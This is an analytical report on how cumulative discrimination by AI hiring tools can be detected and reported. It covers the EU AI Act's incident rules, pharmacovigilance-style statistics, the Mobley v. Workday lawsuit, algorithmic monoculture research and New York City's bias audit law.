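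The Commission gives no number for "large scale", although it does for property damage, which must exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. Its examples of reportable infringements are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A provider could easily conclude that a one-point gap isn't comparable to these.

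Employers will have even more trouble with the threshold. An average customer of the CV company receives about 3,350 applications from women a year, and with the one-point gap it shortlists about 33 fewer of them. If it tests for the gap after a full year, it has about a 28 percent chance of finding it. If all 300 employers ran that test, about 85 of them would find a significant difference, but each would see a problem that affected a few dozen women and could not tell that it was part of a much larger one.

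### Whether active monitoring closes the gap

The provider can see the scale of the gap between men and women in its combined records within weeks. Active monitoring therefore solves the employers' problem, provided that the provider compares the two groups. Article 72 doesn't prescribe this comparison, and a provider that never makes it may never become "aware" of an incident.

The provider may have only each employer's totals for ethnicity, because Article 4a bars employers from passing on sensitive data. If several companies' tools together cause the harm, even a conscientious provider sees only its own share of it.

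Monitoring also can't establish that a gap is unlawful. EU law allows some practices that disadvantage one group if they serve a legitimate aim and are appropriate and necessary. A company that finds a one-point gap can claim that its criteria are justified and that it therefore has no infringement to report. An authority could dispute that claim only if it learned about the gap.

Rare errors can also escape the reporting duty. Suppose the company discovers that its tool gives about twenty people a year a false criminal record. Because it knows how few cases there are, it can argue that they don't amount to an infringement on a large scale. It might still have to inform the authority under Article 20, but the threshold for that duty is also uncertain.

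The final guidance could make the scale easier to judge by defining it as the number of people affected by a tool across all its deployers. It could also recommend that employers tell the provider about suspected discrimination even when they know of only a few cases. The provider could then investigate, and the authority would receive one report about the tool instead of 85 about individual employers.

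The European Commission requires providers to report a widespread infringement within two days only if it is also a serious incident. A widespread infringement is one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. A hiring tool that excluded an ethnic minority in five countries might qualify, but the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether discrimination in hiring counts. If it does, this harm would have the shortest reporting deadline even though it takes the longest to establish. A provider would be wise to decide in its monitoring plan which statistical result counts as becoming aware of the harm, and to send an incomplete report when it gets that result.

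### Trend reporting for medical devices

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation imposes a duty that Article 73 of the AI Act does not. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase is large enough to threaten the balance between the device's benefits and risks. They compare the data with the frequency they predicted in their documentation, and they must specify the statistical method and observation period in their surveillance plan.

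Suppose an insulin pump's screen freezes about five times per 10,000 days of use, as the manufacturer predicted, and patients restart the pump without being hurt. If the rate rises to twelve after a software update, the increase may be reportable because a patient could eventually miss a dose, even though no single freeze is a serious incident.

This works partly because the regulation defines "incident" broadly. As the European Commission notes, the term includes any malfunction or deterioration in performance, inadequate information from the manufacturer, and undesirable side effects. The AI Act defines only serious incidents and doesn't require lesser ones to be reported, alone or in aggregate. If recruiters have to correct three times as many of the CV tool's mistakes after an update, the company must deal with this in its own monitoring but need not report it under Article 73 unless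 one of the four outcomes follows.

Trend reporting would suit AI systems that get worse after an update, but it would miss a harm that was there from the start, because a constant gap never increases. The manufacturer also predicts the normal frequency, and a high prediction makes an increase less likely to count as significant. A version for hiring tools would therefore need to limit the size of a gap as well as its growth. The medical rules may also change, since the Commission proposed revising the regulation in December 2025.

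### How many reports get lost

All these duties depend on somebody recognising a harm and reporting it. This rarely happens with drug side effects. In *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of side effects reported with an estimate of how many occurred. In the median study, 94 percent went unreported.

If people likewise report only 6 percent of the cases of an AI harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses, 500,000 uses will lead to about 50 cases and three reports on average. There is a 42 percent chance of fewer than three reports and a 5 percent chance of none. The table shows how the reporting rate changes the number of uses needed, and how long the CV tool takes to reach that number at two million applications a year.

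| Share of cases reported | Uses needed for three expected reports | Time for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | Less than a week |
| 6% | 500,000 | Three months |
| 1% | 3 million | Eighteen months |

The false criminal record is ten times rarer, so even at a 6 percent reporting rate, collecting three reports would take two and a half years.

Nobody knows the reporting rate for hiring tools, but it may be lower than the rate for drugs. A doctor sees that a patient is ill and knows which drug the patient took, whereas a rejected applicant usually sees no sign of an error. A report about an AI system also has to go through more steps. If applicants complain to the employer in 40 percent of cases, employers tell the provider about 40 percent of those complaints, and the provider reports 40 percent of what it hears, about 6 percent of cases reach the authority. A provider that fully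 complied with Article 73 would raise that to 16 percent. Raising it further would require employers to pass on more complaints and applicants to learn why they were rejected.

The reporting rate can also change. If a newspaper article about the tool made people three times as likely to complain, the number of reports would triple even if the tool stayed the same. A company could halve the number of reports by making its complaint form harder to find.

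### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators often know how many reports they have received about a medicine but not how many people took it, so they compare the reports with one another. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) shows whether a particular problem makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about other products.

An authority could use it for hiring tools. Suppose that it has received the following reports, with invented numbers.

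| | False criminal record | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CV tool | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| All other hiring tools | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

False criminal records make up 12 of the 80 reports about the CV tool, or 15 percent, and 30 of the 1,000 reports about other tools, or 3 percent. The ratio is

PRR = (12/80) / (30/1,000) = 0.15/0.03 = 5

In 2001 the drug-safety researchers Evans, Waller and Davis proposed a rule that regulators still use in various forms. Under this rule, a result counts as a signal if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. Here it is above 25, so the CV tool meets the rule and the authority should investigate.

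A PRR of 5 does not mean that the CV tool makes this error five times as often, because the PRR does not account for how many applications each group of tools handled. If the CV tool handled two million and the others 25 million, the CV tool had 6 reports of false criminal records per million applications and the others had 1.2, so the reported error was five times as common. If the others handled only five million, both had 6 reports per million. The PRR is still 5, but only because the CV tool had fewer reports per application about other problems.

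The ratio can also miss a problem. If a bad update doubled every kind of complaint about the CV tool, 24 of 160 reports would be about false criminal records, and the PRR would not change. Even with a denominator, an authority can calculate only the rate of reports. To calculate the rate of errors, it also has to know what share of errors people report.

AI providers could supply the missing denominator from their logs. If they included in each incident report the number of applications the faulty version had processed, the authority could at least compare reports per million uses. The authority would also need common categories for incidents. Drug regulators code side effects with a standard medical dictionary, so that "rash" and "skin eruption" are counted together. Without a similar standard, one provider might file the false criminal record under data errors and another under unfair scoring.

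The one-point gap between men and women may not have a row in the table, because the women it affects have nothing specific to report.

### What public databases collect

Public databases of AI incidents have existed for years and don't depend on the AI Act. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs one of them, the AI Incident Database, and anyone can submit a case to it. Submissions are usually links to news articles. Editors check them and group articles about the same event into one incident. The records include the date, place, sector and technology, and outside research groups have added classifications to some of them.

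The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, relies more on automation. Software for its AI Incidents Monitor searches the world's news for reports of harm from AI and groups them into events. The OECD has also proposed a common reporting framework so that countries can record incidents in the same way. It lists 29 items, such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. The European Commission wants reports under the AI Act to match this framework as far as possible.

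The OECD's definitions suit cumulative harm better than the Act's in some ways. As the Commission's draft quotes them, an AI incident can be an "event, circumstance or series of events". A year of slightly unequal shortlists would fit that description. The OECD also uses the term "AI hazard" for events that could have caused harm but didn't. A recruiter who noticed the false criminal record in time could report a hazard, but Article 73 would not require a report.

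A monitor that searches the news can find a series of events only after somebody has discovered it and a journalist has written about it. Both databases over-represent dramatic cases, well-known companies and countries with an active press. A chatbot's insult to a celebrity may appear in hundreds of articles, while an error in a regional employer's software may go unreported. A rise in recorded incidents from one year to the next may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from editors.

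Publicity can prompt an authority to ask for missing information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a press report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details after safety incidents at both companies made headlines. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. News coverage had evidently not provided a count, even for two of the most closely watched companies in the field. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under the Act.

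The databases are most useful for finding out what can go wrong. A provider preparing a risk assessment can look up how similar tools have failed and test its own for the same faults. One well-described case is enough for this, even without a figure for how often the tools were used.

### A study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to use the AI Incident Database to find out whether the safeguards that regulators rely on after release are visible when AI systems fail. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from 1,365 records, leaving out deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, among others. A program then searched the articles and other data on each incident for signs of compliance with the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency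 NIST. For example, it counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system.

For 77.1 percent of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Among the incidents to which they considered Article 73 applicable, they found no evidence of a report for 82.9 percent. In 57.5 percent of all cases, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, but mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Data protection law applied to 219 incidents, and for 92.2 percent of these there was too little public information for a verdict.

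These figures are weak evidence of whether companies broke the AI Act. The incidents come from many countries, and nearly all happened before the monitoring and reporting duties could have applied on any reading of the law. A newspaper article about a biased tool may also leave out monitoring that the developer did carry out. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence does not prove a violation, but still label the 77.1 percent non-compliant.

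Mumtaz and colleagues found that companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. They rated 87.5 percent of those 24 as fully or partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 percent of the 456 that journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts discovered. They conclude that internal monitoring may be the most effective single measure available, and suggest that if it became normal, compliance could rise from below 10 percent to above 85 percent.

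The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the method partly builds in the result. The program judged whether a company had complied with the monitoring duty partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident that the company's own monitoring had detected was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. A significance test can rule out chance as the cause of the difference, but not this circularity. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the group of 24 is small, that companies which monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses problems which companies find and fix before they become public. They have not yet compared the program's ratings with those of legal experts.

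The finding that outsiders discovered 95 percent of the incidents depends less on the program's judgement, and it is a good reason to protect complaints, journalism and independent research even after the reporting duties begin. But it covers only incidents that became public. If a company finds a gap during a weekly check and closes it within days, the case will probably never enter the database.

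## Workday and hiring tools shared by many employers

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not otherwise publish or report. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, one of the largest makers of recruitment software, in a US federal court. They claim that its AI features disadvantage Black, older, disabled and female applicants at many employers at once. In nearly four years, the court has ruled on which claims may go ahead, but no judge or jury has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

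Employers use Workday's platform to collect and process job applications. In 2024, they received more than 356 million applications through it and made more than 27 million job offers. The plaintiffs took these figures from a Workday witness's testimony, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

### One man's hundred rejections

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises the allegations of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says,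 matched those of the contract work he was already doing there. His CV listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age.

Mobley had no statistics on how the software treated other people, but he didn't need them yet. When a defendant asks a US court to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they plausibly amount to a violation of the law. The remaining part of the case rests on disparate impact, the rule that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

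In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. She compared Mobley's record to a hundred qualified applicants with his characteristics all being rejected by one employer. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had given no facts suggesting that Workday intended this result.

The comparison was good enough for a first hearing, but it would be weak statistical evidence because Mobley's applications all shared whatever weaknesses his CV had, unlike applications from a hundred different people. The 2024 figures imply about one offer for every 13 applications. About one applicant in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row at that rate, but about one in eight would if their chance were 2 percent each time.

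### A vendor as the employer's agent

Workday argued that US discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Mobley had not described an employment agency, since he found the vacancies himself. But the law also counts an employer's agent as an employer. She ruled that a vendor can be an agent, and liable in its own right, if employers give it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether a person or a program does the task.

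Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drop everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged, and still has to prove, that Workday's tools do take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to customers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable.

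In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed on similar grounds. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for what it does at its California headquarters, even if the applicant lives elsewhere. Lin also allowed a claim that the tools pick up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. Workday had told Fortune (2025) that its AI compares applicants' qualifications with the employer's requirements and is not trained to identify traits such as race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the alleged harm could still occur, because a tool can penalise a gap in employment without identifying its cause.

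### The age claim and its 15,000 plaintiffs

In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020. To be included, they must have had their application scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI without being recommended, and the AI must have either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

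The plaintiffs again needed only plausible claims, and the immediate effect was that eligible people would be notified of the case. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin answered that this estimate ignored the limits in the definition, and that the scale of an alleged wrong doesn't justify withholding notice.

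Under her reasoning about injury, applicants who ask the court to stop the practice need to show only that they had to compete on unequal terms and plan to apply through Workday again. They don't have to show that they would have got a particular job. This matters for cumulative harm because someone who lost a small part of their chance at each of thirty employers could never show that. Applicants who want compensation may have to show that they were qualified.

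According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin extended the group in July 2025 to people scored or screened by HiredScore, a tool Workday had acquired. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview, and more than 15,000 did.

The age claim could still fail on legal grounds unrelated to the software. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Federal agencies are unlikely to step in if the plaintiffs lose. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump ordered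 them to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

### Workday's defence and the missing data

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

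Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It also argues that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that the AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. The expert also did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others had produced did not include ages.

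These are arguments rather than findings, and applicants could hardly get the missing scores themselves. Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have switched on AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also look up the grade that one feature, Candidate Skills Match, gave an applicant, such as "strong", "fair" or "low". Checking whether older people got lower grades also requires applicants' ages or a substitute, and Lin expected at the time that graduation years or work history could serve as one.

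Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, since the people who gave declarations joined the case because employers kept turning them down, and most applications fail at any employer. The comparison also includes no younger applicants.

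But a division between employers that use a feature and employers that don't is exactly what a good study needs. Suppose that 10 percent of younger applicants and 9 percent of older ones get interviews at both kinds of employer. Some employers then switch the feature on, and their rate for older applicants falls to 7 percent, while nothing changes elsewhere. The gap has grown by two points only where the feature is in use, which points to the feature. An employer looking at its own files would see the same fall but could not rule out a change in the job market. (The study could still mislead if employers tended to change recruiters or job requirements at the same time.)

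Differences between employers are useful to a statistician if the analysis compares applicants within each employer before combining the results, although Workday argues that these differences make a group lawsuit unworkable.

Mobley's complaint also alleges that Workday's platform uses pymetrics, the game-based tests that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday says this feature only connects customers to other companies' AI. The gaps in the pymetrics data are therefore not evidence about Workday's own scores.

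### Repeated rejection in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects 90 percent of them. If every applicant has the same chance and the employers decide independently, all ten will reject about 35 percent of the applicants (0.9¹⁰). If all ten use the same score and cutoff, they will reject the same 900 people, or 90 percent.

Each employer shortlists 100 people either way, for a total of 1,000 places. About 650 people get at least one place when employers choose independently, but the same 100 people get them all when employers share a score. Between these extremes, the number of people shortlisted depends on how many different tools the employers use.

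| Tools used by the ten employers | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Ten, one each | 35% |
| Five, each shared by two employers | 59% |
| Two, each shared by five employers | 81% |
| One | 90% |

An employer's own audit gives the same result whether ten employers score applicants independently or all use one shared score. If each employer shortlists 10 percent of men and 9 percent of women, each finds an impact ratio of 0.9. With independent scoring, 65 percent of men and 61 percent of women reach at least one of the ten shortlists, a ratio of 0.94. With a shared score, only 10 percent of men and 9 percent of women do, and the ratio stays at 0.9. Mandatory bias audits that only compare selection rates, as New York City's do, would miss this difference.

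Applying to more employers also stops helping when they all use the same score. Applying to twenty independent employers instead of ten raises the chance of at least one shortlist place from 65 to 88 percent, but with one shared score the chance stays at 10 percent. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), see an advantage in this, because people who can send out more applications gain less from doing so. In their model, a shared algorithm also gets more applicants into their first-choice job, though employers tend to hire weaker candidates.

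### Why employers might share a tool anyway

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied how shared hiring algorithms affect employers in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can get its list from its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or from an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. For a broad class of errors, they proved that both firms can end up with worse hires when they use the algorithm than when neither does, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters and is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does.

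An invented example with one of their error models shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely for recruiters and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm. Recruiters therefore rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

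| This firm uses | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 61.8 instead of 62.1. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, both firms rely on the same mistaken rating, whereas a second team of recruiters might have spotted her.

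Employers lose very little by sharing an algorithm, and the loss disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61 percent of the time. Employers can therefore benefit from a good enough shared tool and have little reason to worry about monoculture, even though the applicants it wrongly ranks last are no better off.

### From shared tools to similar ones

Employers can make mistakes about the same people even if they buy different products. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) divided how often several systems all fail the same person by how often this would happen if their failures were independent. For example, two systems that each fail 10 percent of people would both fail the same person 1 percent of the time if their failures were independent. If they actually both fail the same person 4 percent of the time, the ratio is 4.

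In experiments on standard fairness datasets, models trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied systems already in use, rather than laboratory models, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), using 11 datasets of text, images and speech. They found that every available system failed some of the same people. When one system improved, it mostly helped people for whom another system already worked. In a separate test on skin images, they found racial disparities in the models' shared failures that did not appear in human judgements. None of this work involved hiring, but it suggests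 that better tools will not necessarily help the people whom every tool gets wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. The 60 percent figure describes older models, most of which have since been replaced. If mistakes have continued to become more alike as models improve, employers that buy from competing vendors may be getting tools that are less independent than they think.

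Employers that buy hiring tools from rival vendors may still be relying on the same model. In the kind of tool that Punzi and colleagues examined, an outside language model reads the CVs. If two vendors use the same one, both tools may misread "taught mathematics in a prison" in the same way, and the employers may not know that the tools share a model.

### Experiments with language models that rank CVs

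A shared bias matters most if it helps or hurts the same groups at every employer. To test for this kind of bias, An, Huang and colleagues had language models from several developers score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). The models scored women higher and Black men lower than otherwise similar candidates. At a given score cutoff, this could change a person's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

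Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks got a different result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When they added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, every model they tested favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent. Simple instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in less detailed tests, were no longer reliable.

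The two studies report conflicting results for Black men, so a regulator cannot use either to predict whom a particular tool will harm. Together they show that bias depends heavily on the setting, and Karvonen and Marks also show that different models can be biased in the same direction in the same setting. By contrast, a bias that a model picks up from the wording of job advertisements would vary between employers, so an applicant might escape it by applying elsewhere.

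Language models prefer their own writing, so if employers share a model, an applicant who writes her own CV would be at a disadvantage with all of them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who had written their CVs with the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own. Applicants could rewrite their CVs if they knew which model employers used, but employers rarely tell them. Nobody can attribute such differences to the models from real hiring data, because qualifications aren't controlled there as they were in these experiments.

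### Whether the shared rejections are mistakes

The people whom every employer rejects may be weaker candidates. Suppose that half the applicants have a 19 percent chance of being accepted by each employer and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent, and the employers still decide independently. All ten employers reject 12 percent of the stronger half and 90 percent of the weaker half, or 51 percent of applicants overall. An investigator who expected 35 percent would wrongly take the higher figure as a sign that the employers share a tool.

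Human recruiters also agree with one another, sometimes for bad reasons. In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent invented CVs to about 3,000 job postings in the United States. Employers responded less often the longer an applicant had been out of work. Someone kept out of work by a long illness could therefore be rejected everywhere, even if no employer used screening software.

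Racial discrimination by human recruiters may vary more between employers than discrimination by a shared tool. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a response by about two percentage points on average, but the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost responses. A Black applicant could therefore avoid much of the discrimination by applying to the other companies. That option would disappear if all 108 companies adopted the same biased tool. A fair tool, however, could help Black applicants most at the companies that now discriminate most.

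Qualifications can explain much of an applicant's repeated rejection, but not why the same person does better when applying for similar jobs at employers that use a different tool. Investigators should therefore compare the same person's results across tools, and the evidence would be stronger if they could run the same CV through both. They could also follow people whom a tool rejected and another employer hired. If these people did the job as well as those with high scores, the tool was probably wrong about them, though the two jobs might require different skills.

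### Linking records across employers

For each application, a linked dataset would need a code for the person, the employer and type of job, the tool and its version, the score and cutoff, and the result. Among applicants with similar experience, an analyst could then compare the number rejected by every employer they applied to with the number expected from each employer's rejection rate. If the excess were concentrated among employers using the same tool, and shrank when one of them switched to another, the tool would be the likely cause. If the dataset also included age and disability, the analyst could check whether the people rejected everywhere were disproportionately old or disabled.

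Workday hosts much of this information and is in the best position to detect repeated rejection, but its contracts with customers forbid it to access applicants' confidential personal data. Lin noted that the contracts make an exception for court orders. It took a lawsuit to reopen the question of whether Workday could access the data. European providers face additional limits on sharing sensitive data under the AI Act and data protection law.

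The promise also protects applicants. If a recruiter obtained a file showing who had been rejected by hundreds of employers, it could serve as a blacklist. An independent research body could hold the codes and release only totals, perhaps using the kind of secure calculation that He and colleagues proposed for ethnicity data.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to studies that count repeated rejections, because the analyst needs to know that two employers used the same version of a tool but doesn't need its code or the weights it gives to different skills. Secrecy is a greater obstacle to finding out why a tool rejects someone, or whether two vendors rely on the same language model.

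On March 9, 2027, Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion to certify the nationwide classes and Workday's motion to break up the age group. If she grants Workday's motion, each of the 15,000 people in the group would have to continue alone, and few could afford a statistical study of hundreds of employers.

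## New York City's bias audit law

The plaintiffs in the Workday case still lack the data to show how its software scores older applicants. New York City requires employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results, but the audits cover only sex and race. The city began enforcing this law, the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, on July 5, 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded.

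### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially" narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, if an employer ranks applicants by a CV tool's score and a written test, the law applies when the score counts for 60 percent of the ranking but not when each counts for half.

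An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

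A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, with each day of use counting separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The employer is liable for these penalties, and the vendor has no duties under the law. The EU AI Act, by contrast, puts most duties on the provider.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

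The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The department's rule includes a worked example with data on 2,571 applicants to several employers, divided into 14 groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
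| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

White men have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black men is 42.0/52.2, or about 0.81. The auditor also has to calculate ratios for sex and race separately. Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98 and Black applicants 0.84, so neither figure shows the lower ratio for Black men.

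Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. An employer with a lower ratio can still defend its criteria as relevant to the job, and employers can lose discrimination cases even when their ratio is higher. Since President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to stop using disparate impact, applicants have had to rely more on their own lawsuits and on state and city authorities.

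Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In its 2023 FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the department explains that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although discrimination law still applies. The second example in the department's rule is a tool that scores "culture fit", with a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144 alone, the employer could post that figure and keep using the tool.

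A fixed threshold can also flag the wrong group. In the table, only the Native American women fall below 0.8, but if the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. The gap between Black and white men is much stronger evidence of a real difference, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.4 percent of the time. The full table allows 13 comparisons with white men, however, so one such result is less surprising than it would be in a single comparison. The rule does not require auditors to test whether a gap could be due to chance.

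### What the audit leaves out

The audit does not cover age or disability, so an employer could comply with the law even if its tool rejected every applicant over 50. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the choice of groups and metrics among the problems they encountered when building audit software for the law.

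Auditors may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The department introduced this exception because ratios for a handful of people are unreliable, but a percentage is a poor way to identify small groups. In the "culture fit" example, with 168 applicants, the exception would not cover a group of four people. In an audit of a million applications, it would cover a group of 19,000, even though about 13,500 people per group are enough to detect a one-point gap. The summary must still give the excluded group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had left out 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

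If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but 12 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women are in the top tenth. The auditor would report a ratio of 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio for interviews would be 0.67.

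The audit also does not check accuracy. A tool that picked applicants by lottery, regardless of whether they could do the job, would have nearly perfect ratios in a large sample. The audit would also miss the tool that mistakes a prison teacher for a criminal, unless the error affected one sex or ethnic group often enough to shift the averages.

An audit can be up to a year old, so the auditor's data may come mostly from versions of the tool no longer in use. Employers can also restrict the data to a certain period or region. The department says the audit should explain any such limit, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

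### When employers can use each other's data

Most employers have too few applicants to detect anything but a large gap, so the law lets an auditor pool data from several users of the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set standards for test data, though the summary must explain where the test data came from. An employer with three years of adequate data cannot choose test data instead. Auditors may not guess applicants' sex or race, for instance from their names. They must report how many people they left out because this information was missing. That could be most people, as it was for race in the pymetrics data.

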